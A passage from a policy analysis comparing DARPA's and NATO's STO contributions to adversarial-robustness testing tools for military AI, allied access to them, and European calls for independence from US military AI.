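The STO's most direct contact with military practice has been through trials. Staff used the prototype decision aid ANTICIPE in a NATO exercise, while public evidence doesn't show comparable use of the XAI Toolkit. But one trial doesn't amount to adoption, and the prototype could go back to the laboratory afterwards.

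NATO tends to keep its reports behind a login, which also limits its influence on research. A doctoral student can find GARD's papers, rerun the code and publish an improvement within months. An STO report may reach the right official but never be cited in the scientific literature. Counting citations would therefore favour DARPA even if the two bodies had the same effect on armed forces.

### Who deserves the credit?

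ART existed before GARD. Bruce Draper, who managed the programme, said only that GARD "made it better", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*. FedScoop describes ART as an academic project that DARPA later took up, so it would be wrong to credit DARPA with all 1.9 million downloads. DARPA's contribution is the difference between ART as it is and what IBM would have built without the money, which can't be measured because that other version doesn't exist.

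The XAI Toolkit is stronger evidence that DARPA made a difference. Kitware took part in DARPA's XAI programme, which led directly to the project that built the toolkit. But researchers were making saliency maps before XAI began, and a company with defence customers might eventually have packaged them. DARPA probably got the toolkit built some years earlier and made it more suitable for the military.

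The field was also growing quickly on its own. The US Army paid for research on tampering with training data while GARD was running, and Google's researchers worked with GARD's teams on some of the algorithms. A military supplier that now tests its model with an adaptive attack may be following DARPA's example, or it may have hired a graduate who learned the technique from academic papers DARPA didn't fund.

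Separating DARPA from NATO is even harder, because some of the same organisations work for both. MITRE worked on GARD's collection of photographed patches, led both of the STO's 2023 exploratory teams and runs ATLAS. Tien Pham, the MITRE researcher who helped start the teams, supports the American representatives on the STO's information systems panel.

Suppose the Dutch defence ministry decides in 2027 that every new drone must be tested against attacks that use printed patches. The official who wrote the rule might have read a GARD paper, heard a MITRE researcher at an STO meeting, looked through ATLAS, or asked TNO, the Dutch research organisation that reviews defences against such attacks, and quite possibly did all four. DARPA, NATO, MITRE and TNO could each truthfully claim part of the credit for the rule.

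Whoever first had the idea, DARPA and the STO each did things the others were unlikely to do. DARPA paid for photographs of real patches and for shared test software, which companies had little commercial reason to produce for free. The STO gave researchers access to officers, exercises and classified data from several countries.

### What other allies can use

ART's licence lets anyone use, copy and change the software, and the XAI Toolkit is also open source. A Norwegian laboratory can test its own drone with both, and its copies would keep working even if US policy changed.

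Allies can use JATIC's public tools and guides, but getting help with them is harder. In 2024 CDAO restricted JATIC's own site, where American testers get the current versions and tell developers what they need, to people with an email address from the US military, the US government or certain US research centres. The site was therefore closed to most allies, although CDAO counts "international allies" among the groups it wants to reassure about American military AI.

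Software is also the cheaper part of a test. The Norwegians would still need thousands of labelled photographs from their own cameras, people who can recognize a serious failure, and access to the model. If the American company that sold them the drone did not share the model's internals, they could use only methods that work from the model's outputs, such as RISE.

Newer American programmes offer allies less than GARD did, since SABER's results need US clearance and AI Forge pays only American universities. NSF wants AI Forge to increase the exchange of people and ideas between universities, leading AI companies and government. Europeans may be able to read some of the resulting papers, since the programme supports research that companies don't yet compete over. But they will have no formal part in choosing the research questions and are unlikely to get the same access to American companies'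 models.

### Should Europe plan to do without?

The International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS), a think tank in Estonia, argued in November 2026 that European members of NATO must be able to use military AI without the United States, especially advanced models that coordinate operations on land, at sea, in the air and elsewhere. It called for Europe to deploy military AI faster, but coherently and safely, and to build an entire AI industry of its own (ICDS, 2026).

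The argument rests partly on a change in American policy. Under American leadership, NATO's members had begun to agree on principles for responsible military AI, and Europeans assumed that weapons they bought from the United States would follow them. According to ICDS, the second Trump administration has set aside many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy. The administration now puts speed first and rejects regulatory limits, while European governments give more attention to safety, transparency and accountability.

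ICDS makes a good case about models. If a European headquarters relies on an American company's model to plan operations, the company or the US government could restrict it, change it or stop updating it during a crisis. Open test tools carry much less of this risk. Europe could copy ART today and hire engineers to maintain it for far less than the cost of training an advanced model. The security flaw in ART shows why Europe would need those engineers regardless of US policy.

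Europe's more serious dependence on the US is for evidence, because the best account of how an enemy could deceive an American drone may be in a classified US report. A shared policy made it easier to trust the seller's tests. The more the two sides disagree about what counts as safe enough, the more tests Europeans will have to repeat themselves. The STO could spread the cost of repeating them among several countries, and in principle it already has the experts and procedures to do so.

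Working separately also has drawbacks. Separate tests could produce results that allies can't compare, and two weaker toolkits would be worse than one good one. European governments could reduce both problems by contributing to the open American tools while keeping their own copies.

American participation in NATO's research is less certain than it was. In January 2026 RBC-Ukraine relayed a Reuters report that the United States would cut its staff in some NATO bodies from about 400 to about 200, mainly by leaving posts empty when people rotated out. UNN's *Pentagon plans to reduce its participation in NATO structures*, citing the Washington Post, says the cuts affect nearly 30 organisations, including advisory groups and the centres of excellence that train allied forces. Reuters couldn't get a full list of the affected bodies, and neither account names the STO.

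These cuts may not affect the STO's task groups at all, because their members are mostly scientists who keep their jobs at home and aren't posted to NATO. The STO's permanent offices are more exposed, since member countries lend them military staff. After a larger American withdrawal, a task group on AI could continue without an American as long as four other countries stayed. But Americans led both of the 2023 teams on AI, and the 2025 symposium on AI security met in Virginia, so the remaining members would also have to replace some of the people who propose subjects and organise the work.
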